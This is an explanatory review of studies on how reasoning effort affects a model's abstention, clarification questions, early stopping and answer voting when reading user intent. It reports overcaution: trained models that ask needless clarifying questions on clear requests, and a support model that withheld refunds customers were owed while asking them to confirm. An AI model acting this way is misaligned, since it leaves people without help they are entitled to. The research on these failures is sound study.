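The average improvement in abstention is given as 14.7% in the paper's abstract and 17.5 points in its main text. Reasoning traces also became 44% shorter. The researchers trained the same models with two simpler rewards, one for correctness alone and one for correctness with a penalty on long traces. These comparisons suggest that shorter reasoning didn't cause most of the improvement.

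| Reward used in training | Tokens per trace, unanswerable questions | Abstention, subjective or false-premise questions | Abstention, other unanswerable questions | Change in answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 46% | 69% | |
| Correctness | 1,170 | 73% | 85% | −2 points |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 73% | 84% | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 61% | 77% | −3 points |

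(The abstention figures cover the models with about 4 billion parameters on *AbstentionBench*. The token counts and accuracy changes also include an 8-billion-parameter model and the maths problems.)

Rewarding correctness alone barely shortened the traces, but it improved abstention more than SURE did. Adding the length penalty cut traces to about a fifth of that length, and models abstained just as often. On the maths problems, correctness-only training also matched or beat SURE in three of the four models. The main thing missing from the original models' training was probably a reward for declining to answer. If every training problem has an answer, as in typical maths practice, a model is never rewarded for saying that a number is missing. SURE still has practical advantages, since it halved trace length on unanswerable questions with little loss of accuracy on answerable ones.

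Cutting the reasoning short didn't work well by itself either. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried an existing method on one of the models. When a probe indicates that the question looks unanswerable, software stops the trace and tells the model to abstain. Abstention accuracy stayed at 79%, and the model wrongly declined a third of the answerable questions. SURE training raised accuracy to 83%, and the model wrongly declined 18% of the answerable questions.

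The researchers also tested longer reasoning with a prompt that called the task very important and asked for detailed reasoning. It added an average of 293 tokens to the original models' traces on unanswerable questions, but the researchers don't report whether the models abstained more. The prompt also told models to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so a change in abstention wouldn't have isolated the effect of longer reasoning.

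The comparison with people used responses from 83 participants, who judged whether questions were answerable and then explained their answers. Participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. Their task was easier in one respect, because they had seen examples of both kinds and had a button marked "Not definitively answerable".

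When people did answer an unanswerable question, they sometimes relied on their own circumstances. For example, they might name their own country's prime minister when asked who the prime minister is. That counts as an error on the test, but an assistant that knows where its user lives should usually name that country's prime minister, because the context makes that reading very likely.

### Asking in the middle of the trace

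Instead of making a model stop when it notices a gap, developers can train it to ask and then continue. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, call their method Proactive Interactive Reasoning. The first stage teaches the model what a question in the middle of a trace looks like:

1. DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace for each training question, and software splits it into steps.
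2. For each step, the software calculates the average of −log(probability) over its tokens. A high value means that the model found its own words hard to predict, which the researchers treat as a sign of uncertainty.
3. At the most uncertain steps, another model inserts a question to the user and a plausible reply.
4. A smaller reasoning model learns to imitate the resulting traces.

In the second stage, the model practises on tasks with incomplete requests while another model plays the user. It earns a base reward *S* for a correct answer, plus a bonus of *S* × *E* × *H* if it asked any questions, and nothing for a wrong answer. *H* is another model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. *E* is (5 − *n*)/4 for *n* questions, so it is 1 for one question, 0.75 for two and 0 for five.

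Both stages mattered. After the first stage alone, the model's accuracy on the maths tasks fell from 15.2% to 9.7%, because it had learned the format without learning when a question was useful. Chen and colleagues also trained a "self-play" version that wrote the user's replies itself. Comparing the two versions shows how much real replies are worth:

| Model | Maths, correct | Code, passed | Document editing, BLEU |
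|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 15.2% | 9.1% | 34.9 |
| Trained, writes its own replies | 20.8% | 10.9% | 41.1 |
| Trained, simulated user replies | 32.7% | 22.9% | 41.4 |

On the maths tasks, the two trained versions both used about 1,700 tokens, but the one that got replies from the user was right 11.9 percentage points more often. It also used less than half as many tokens as the original model. On document editing, the replies barely improved the results.

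The method makes models ask too often when requests are clear. On a set of questions about short passages, in effect half ambiguous and half clear, the trained model chose correctly between asking and answering 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-4o. It asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o, but answered only 70.5% of the clear questions directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o. The reward may be part of the reason, because as written it is up to twice as large for a correct answer after one question as for a correct answer without any. It therefore relies on the rating model to recognise needless questions.

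The 60.0% gives equal weight to ambiguous and unambiguous questions. In the dataset's own test set, only 123 of 1,055 questions are ambiguous. With that mix, GPT-4o would correctly choose whether to ask 86% of the time and the trained model 68%. The trained model would serve users better only if failing to ask were more than about 5.6 times as bad as asking a needless clarifying question. In the example of the two meetings, failing to ask wastes two minutes overall and a needless question wastes one, so GPT-4o, which asks less often, would serve users better.

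In a blind comparison, people preferred the trained model in 52% of cases and the original type of reasoning model in 20%. The eight participants came from the research group, and every problem had something missing, so the study didn't test how people react to unnecessary questions.

### Answering several readings at once

A model can also avoid the choice between asking and guessing by answering each plausible reading. If a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to give up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. Their method, IntentRL, works as follows:

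1. The model reasons about possible ambiguities, then writes its interpretations and answers one after another, so that each can take account of the earlier ones.
2. Software matches the model's answers one-to-one with the known correct answers, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. If the question is ambiguous, the reward is recall, the share of correct answers that the model gave.
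4. If the question is clear, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that were correct.

For the film request, the model scores 0.5 for giving one of the two correct answers and 1 for giving both, even if it adds a third, wrong one. For a clear request, it scores 0.5 if it gives a correct answer and a wrong one. The training data needs only the correct answers, not written interpretations or example questions.

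The base model was Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model without built-in thinking. After training, it gave every correct answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests, up from 3.8%. On a second database benchmark, which it hadn't trained on, the share rose from 9.3% to 49.1%. On ambiguous questions about passages, it rose from 45.5% to 61.0%, above the 50.4% that a much larger thinking model reached with prompting alone.

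Saparina and Lapata also compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 at two sizes on all three benchmarks. The thinking version found every correct answer more often in two of the six comparisons, less often in three, and almost equally often in the other. On passages, the thinking models often got stuck on one interpretation. These versions also differ in training, which could explain the results.

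Listing interpretations also gives the user more to read. The trained model often added readings that nobody intended, so only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions about passages were correct, practically the same as before training. Training used three ambiguous examples for every clear one, which may have encouraged the extra readings. The method also suits answers better than actions. An assistant can show two lists of films, but it can't send both versions of the message about Thursday and let the user choose afterwards. It could draft both, and checking them would probably take the user no longer than answering a question.

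### Task, training or budget

Training explains more of the conflict between these results than the other two factors do. Even at the highest settings available, models on DiscoBench ranged from almost never asking to asking about most tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues' models switched from guessing to abstaining when training rewarded abstention, whether their reasoning traces stayed long or shrank by four-fifths. Chen and colleagues' model asked too often, including about clear questions.

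Whether extra thinking helps probably depends on the task. On DiscoBench, an agent may have to search and compare candidates before it can detect that a question is ambiguous, so more effort can reveal new information. In a maths problem with a missing number, the model detects the gap early and can then invent a value as it continues reasoning. This would explain why the two sets of results differ, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies also used different models.

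Budget alone is the least supported explanation. The only comparison that varied effort within one model found a gain of about ten points in recognising ambiguity, and a reminder in the prompt improved detection by at least as much. None of these studies compared low and high effort in the same model with natural stopping. The closest evidence about small budgets is that the models trained with a length penalty abstained as often with 243 tokens of thinking as others did with 1,170. However, they lost 9 points of accuracy on answerable questions, so the short traces were enough for recognising missing information but less reliable for solving problems that could be answered.

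## Getting intent right with little thinking

Many replies get little thinking because nobody changed a setting. Several current models run at medium effort by default, and Anthropic says that Claude may skip thinking for simple queries at this level. Some users and developers deliberately choose a low level, often to save time, since a voice assistant that goes quiet for twenty seconds is hard to talk to. Cost is another reason. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $0.30 per question at low effort and $2.23 at maximum effort on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Anthropic's help page for the Claude app recommends low and medium effort for routine tasks, partly because people can then do more within their usage limits.

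Most everyday messages look routine, so models probably do much of their reading of intent on low budgets.

### Low effort with no other change

Kou and colleagues ran several models at more than one trained effort level, which shows what a user loses by turning the setting down. On LUDWIG, the collection of indirect answers described earlier, going from a model's lowest level to its highest changed accuracy by +3.2 points in gpt-oss-20b, +3.0 in gpt-oss-120b, +6.2 in GPT-5, +2.5 in GPT-5.4 and −2.5 in o4-mini. The interval around each change included zero.

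Qwen3.8-27B can also run without thinking, so Kou and colleagues could measure how much low effort helps. Low and medium effort each raised accuracy on the indirect answers by 8.8 points over no thinking, and the model's default level raised it by 10.5, so low effort brought most of the gain. The test had only 95 items for the open models, so it could have missed a further gain of a few points from high effort.

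Lowering the reasoning effort did not reliably preserve the everyday, pragmatic readings of "some" and "or". GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b kept more of these readings at their lowest effort level. But compared with no thinking, Qwen3.8-27B's pragmatic readings of "or" fell by 37.4 points at low effort, 12.1 at medium and 22.2 at the default. These figures come from small sets of items and have wide intervals.

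### Stopping a long trace early

If a model's trace runs on after it has done its useful work, software can cut it short. Gong and colleagues call their method Slow-to-Fast. It relies on a habit of many reasoning models, which write "wait" when they are about to recheck something or change approach:

1. Software counts how often the model writes "wait" in its trace.
2. After two, it watches for a third. If "wait" is the model's most likely next token, the software inserts a fixed sentence there that tells the model to answer.
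3. The model answers from the reasoning it has so far.

Gong and colleagues tried this on five open models, including three "R1-Distill" models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the traces of its R1 model. The table shows percent accuracy without and then with the method on the three theory-of-mind benchmarks described earlier.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 → 55.7 | 64.8 → 70.0 | 72.9 → 73.1 |
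| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 → 68.2 | 71.4 → 72.4 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 → 39.7 | 49.0 → 50.5 | 55.9 → 56.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 → 70.1 | 70.6 → 70.8 | 77.3 → 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 → 45.1 | 58.6 → 57.8 | 65.5 → 62.6 |

The method's largest gain was 13 points, on HiToM's puzzles about nested beliefs. It helped least on ToMBench, the benchmark closest to reading a user's intent, which includes questions about what people want and intend. The effect there ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.9.

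The HiToM gains may also come from avoiding the output limit discussed earlier. If that limit cut off long replies, making a model answer sooner would raise its score even if its reasoning didn't improve. The plain cap of 1,500 tokens raised Qwen3-8B to 70.6%, about 15 points above Slow-to-Fast. The output limit would explain this gap, because the cap always leaves room for an answer, while a trace with only two "waits" can still hit the limit.

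A cap also has a drawback, because a developer has to set it before knowing what users will ask. Qwen3-32B did best with 2,000 tokens on HiToM and 1,000 on ToMATO, but Gong and colleagues found these values by comparing scores on the benchmarks themselves.

Counting a word is also a crude way to detect wasted thinking. A model that writes "hmm" or "actually" instead would never trigger the rule. The third "wait" may also be the useful one. In the conversation about houseplants, for example, it could be where the model starts to account for the user's cat. An outside developer can't use the method on a model with a hidden trace, which is why Gong and colleagues tested only open models.

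### Answering from the first 128 tokens

Kou and colleagues tried stopping early for a more specific reason. In some models, the everyday reading of "some" is most common after a short stretch of thinking, and further thinking shifts answers toward the literal reading. In their method, software first checks whether the prompt asks what the speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes. If it does, the model answers from the first 128 tokens of its trace. On every other question, its thinking is not cut short.

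They tested this on held-out questions for which the everyday reading counted as correct. Accuracy improved but remained very low, rising from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.2% to 8.1% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

Kou and colleagues describe the method as exploratory. They settled on its details after two earlier rounds of experiments, then froze it and ran it once on the held-out questions. The two models share an 8-billion-parameter base, so the result may not carry over to other models. Accuracy on questions with a literal answer stayed the same only because the method isn't applied to them.

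Their comparison also left out the simplest alternative, switching thinking off for these questions. On a different set of items, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 38.8% of the time with thinking off. The sets may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that "off" is better, but anyone who wants to use early answers should first test the model with thinking off.

The method would be hard to use outside a test, because the software recognises a fixed form of question, which a request like "some of the tests failed, can you take a look?" doesn't follow. Searching for the word "some" wouldn't work either, since "don't deploy if some of the tests fail" has to be read literally.

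Changing what the model thinks about may work better than cutting its thinking short. In a preliminary experiment, Kou and colleagues started the model's reasoning trace with one sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, then let the model continue. Qwen3.5-9B then read "some" in the everyday way 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% after ordinary thinking and 39.7% with thinking off. An equally long sentence about reasoning carefully raised the rate to only 11.5%, so the content of the sentence mattered.

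The same sentence helped Qwen3-8B much less: it went from 0% to 12.8%, while its accuracy on indirect answers fell from 83.5% to 78.2%. Four remedies failed thresholds that Kou and colleagues had set in advance: a sentence at the start of thinking, a check before thinking ends, and two kinds of training on the model's own correct traces.

### Choosing whether to think

Some requests need thinking and others don't, so a system could decide for each one. Gong and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B show how much a good choice might be worth. HiToM has 240 fourth-order questions, such as where Dina thinks Carl thinks Ben thinks Ana thinks the key is. The model answered them with thinking on and off:

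| | Right without thinking | Wrong without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right with thinking | 58 | 49 |
| Wrong with thinking | 39 | 94 |

The model solves 58 questions in both modes, 49 only when it thinks, and 39 only when it doesn't. It therefore solves 107 questions (45%) if it always thinks and 97 (40%) if it never does. With a perfect selector, which always picks a mode that works if there is one, it would solve 146 (61%).

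Gong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two modes have complementary strengths, but luck could produce a similar pattern. If the 107 and 97 correct answers had fallen on questions at random, the two modes would have shared about 43 of them, and the observed overlap of 58 is only somewhat larger. Neither mode can probably be relied on to solve some of the 88 questions that only one got right, and no selector can predict a lucky answer. On others, the long trace may have hit the output limit. Running each mode several times with a higher output limit would show how much of the gap remains.

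A selector that makes mistakes gains much less. Let *h* be the share of the 39 questions on which it correctly turns thinking off, and *f* the share of the 49 on which it wrongly does so. The number solved is

107 + 39*h* − 49*f*

With *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, that comes to about 120, a third of the possible improvement over always thinking. A coin toss (*h* = *f* = 0.5) gives 102, which is worse than always thinking. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 also solved 146 of these questions, without a separate trace or a selector.

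Intent is especially hard for a selector because it has to judge how difficult a request is before anyone has worked out what the request means. Suppose a user writes "Book the same place as last time." This is easy to interpret if they have stayed in only one hotel, but harder if they have stayed in two and complained about the more recent one. A selector that reads only the message can't distinguish these cases. A selector that first looks through the bookings would do better, but it would have done a good part of the interpretation before deciding how much reasoning the request needs. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained for instruction following, described earlier, had an easier task, and most models still did slightly worse with it than with no reasoning at all.

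In current products, the model usually makes this choice. Anthropic's documentation says that at high effort, Claude almost always thinks. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which covers the same models, calls the effort level "soft guidance" and says that at high effort, Claude always thinks. A developer who needs thinking on every request would be safer using either of the two levels above high, where both companies say Claude always thinks. These descriptions cover when Claude tends to think, not how often it chooses correctly. OpenAI's router in GPT-5 also had to choose correctly, but from outside the model.

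Switching settings during a conversation can also cost more than it saves. Developers' systems keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a prompt cache, and charge much less for reading it than for processing the text again. According to Martin, the cache includes the effort and thinking settings, so changing them mid-conversation normally discards it. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are exceptions, but only for changes to effort. Switching to another model also discards the cache, which affects any router that sends messages to different models.

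At hypothetical prices, input costs $4 per million tokens, cache reads cost a tenth of that, and output costs $20 per million. Martin puts the price of rewriting a cache at 1.25 times the normal input price. For a 50,000-token conversation, reading the cache costs 2 cents and rewriting it costs 25. Turning thinking off for one easy message might save 2,000 output tokens, worth 4 cents, but rewriting the cache adds 23 cents, for a net loss of 19 cents. A model that decides for itself when to think, under one fixed effort level, avoids the rewrite.

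Another approach is to check the answer after the model has written it. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer a maths problem, judge its own answer without thinking, and try again if it judged the answer wrong. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, this raised the number solved without thinking from 7 to 13. The result is hard to interpret because the model chose its tokens without randomness and couldn't see its first attempt, so the second should mostly have repeated the first. Iacobacci and colleagues also call the result curious. This kind of check is less promising for intent, because a model that has misread a message may misread it again when it judges the reply.

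### Several short answers instead of one long one

A developer can split the same number of tokens across several shorter traces and combine the answers. The traces can run at the same time, so the user waits little longer than for one of them. This is attractive where speed matters more than cost.

Iacobacci and colleagues used three small open models to compare ways of dividing a thinking budget on 60 competition maths problems. The budgets were minimums, so when a model tried to stop early, software added "Wait" to keep it going. The table adds up the results for the largest budget, a total of 24,000 thinking tokens per problem.

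| How the model used the budget | Solved, of 180 |
|---|---|
| One long trace | 94 |
| Three shorter traces and a majority vote | 98 |
| Three shorter traces, then a written summary of the answers | 105 |
| One answer, then feedback and a revision | 92 |

At this budget, voting gained four problems and self-feedback lost two, although the paper's abstract recommends both over longer thinking. The summary did best, and all of its gain came from the two Qwen models. By the formula given earlier, a comparison of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 17 problems or more, assuming that two methods give different results on a fifth of the problems. So even the summary's lead of 11 could be chance.

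The results with thinking switched off are no clearer. On the 2024 problems, voting over three answers raised the number Qwen3-8B solved from 7 to 10, but lowered the number the smaller Qwen3-4B solved from 7 to 6.

Voting has a more basic limit when the task is to read intent. If each run reads a particular request correctly with probability *q*, and there are two possible readings, the majority of three independent runs is right with probability

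3*q*² − 2*q*³

At *q* = 0.7, a majority vote over three drafts is right 78% of the time, so the vote helps. At *q* = 0.3, it is right 22% of the time, so the vote makes things worse. In the request about Thursday's meeting, if the assistant mentions the hospital appointment in 70% of its drafts, it would mention it 78% of the time after a vote over three. Qwen3-8B, after full thinking, gives the everyday reading of "some" in only about one answer in a hundred, and with a vote it would almost never give that reading.

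Runs of the same model tend to misread a request in the same way because they start from the same weights and the same prompt. If the user's reason for asking is in another chat, none of the runs has access to it. A vote among different models might help with errors that come from training, though models trained on similar text may make similar errors. Voting can't make up for information that none of the models has.

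Votes are also harder to count on messages than on maths answers. Software can check that two answers are both 204, but three drafts of an email will differ in wording even if they rest on the same reading. Iacobacci and colleagues suspected that problems in extracting the answers had hurt their votes, even though those answers were numbers. Another model could compare the drafts, which would take an extra call. The comparison might be more useful than the vote, because drafts that reflect different readings of what the user wants are a reason to ask, though agreement between drafts is weak evidence that the reading is right, for the same reason that votes fail.

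### What developers advise

Martin writes that effort "can be miscalibrated in either direction". When effort is set too high, the model keeps deliberating after there is no more evidence to find, which wastes money and can make the answer worse. When it is too low, the model stops before it has enough evidence. It calls fewer tools, skips a check it would normally have run, and may answer from the first search result when it needed the third, but the answer still looks finished.

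That last risk is the serious one for an assistant with access to a calendar. At low effort, it might find the team's weekly meeting on Thursday, stop looking, and miss the second meeting. Its message wouldn't reveal the mistake. Martin's account suggests that more effort may not improve accuracy on every task, although Docker, whose tools let developers configure models from several companies, describes OpenAI's "xhigh" level as "slower but most accurate".

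He mainly advises running an application's own test cases at several effort levels and comparing the results. If the scores stay flat and aren't already close to perfect, the task doesn't need more thinking. He also recommends trying a stronger model at low effort before a weaker one at high effort. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from cheaper cache reads, but Fable 5.1 would have cost about 40% less even at Fable 5's prices. Anthropic's guide to cutting costs likewise recommends finding the cheapest combination of model and effort that meets the developer's standard, but lists this near the end, after measures that don't limit what the model can do.

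One of Martin's examples, customer support, comes close to reading intent because the model has to work out what a customer needs and apply the company's rules. An automated search started with Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, then moved to Opus 5 and finally Sonnet 5, both at low effort. With Sonnet, accuracy on the tickets used for tuning fell to 88.9%. Claude then read the failed tickets and added rules to the prompt about where to send requests and how refund limits apply. Accuracy returned to 98.9%, and the cost stayed at about 1 cent per ticket.

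Sonnet had lacked the company's rules, and writing them down fixed the problem without any increase in effort. This fits the argument that more thinking can't make up for missing evidence. The final test is less convincing. On 14 tickets not used in the search, the new set-up scored 90.5% and the original 78.6%, a difference of fewer than two tickets. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its newer models are good value at low effort.

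Instructions already in the prompt can also cause problems. Martin tested prompts with planted faults, one of which had contradictory refund rules. Given that prompt, Opus 5.5 withheld four refunds that customers were owed while it asked them to confirm. Even with more effort, it couldn't have known which rule the company preferred.

In a small independent test, Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one mid-tier model three times at each of low, medium and high effort on two tasks, a piece of code with planted faults and ten maths problems. All 18 runs got full marks, so the scores showed no difference between effort levels. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code and a third longer on the maths. By Martin's condition, though, full marks at every level don't show whether harder tasks would benefit from more effort, and Saxton makes the same point.

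Saxton also cites a larger test, in which the company FutureSearch ran more than 150 web research tasks. For three of the four models tested, higher effort gave "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more". FutureSearch attributes this to the difficulty of finding information, which thinking longer doesn't solve. This result is compatible with Martin's warning about low effort if higher effort sometimes makes a model search more and sometimes only makes it think longer about what it has already found.

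To apply this advice to intent, a developer needs to know what users meant, which benchmarks for code or maths can't show. Past conversations are one source, because a correction such as "no, I meant the other one" reveals a misreading and usually what the user meant as well. But many misreadings go uncorrected, so the developer would also need people to check a sample of the replies that nobody complained about.

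### Low-budget uses without a direct test

Gong and colleagues tested early stopping on multiple-choice questions about stories, Kou and colleagues tested it on isolated sentences, and Iacobacci and colleagues tested voting on competition maths. None of them gave a model a user's message and measured whether it did what the user wanted.

For agents, evidence is missing at the low end of the effort scale. Tao and colleagues compared medium effort with high on search questions, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter raised thinking above a standard setting on their simulated phone. Neither comparison measures what an agent overlooks at low effort, where Martin expects it to check less. A fair test would let the agent finish at each effort level and record both what it looked up and whether it passed, so that researchers could distinguish a failure to check from a failure to understand.

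The evidence on long conversations has a similar gap, because Ye and colleagues compared only thinking "on" with thinking "off". Running their conversations at low and high effort would be a start, but only 34 of the tasks depend on a detail from much earlier in the conversation. A researcher would need about 630 such tasks to detect a difference of 5 points if the two settings disagreed on a fifth of them.
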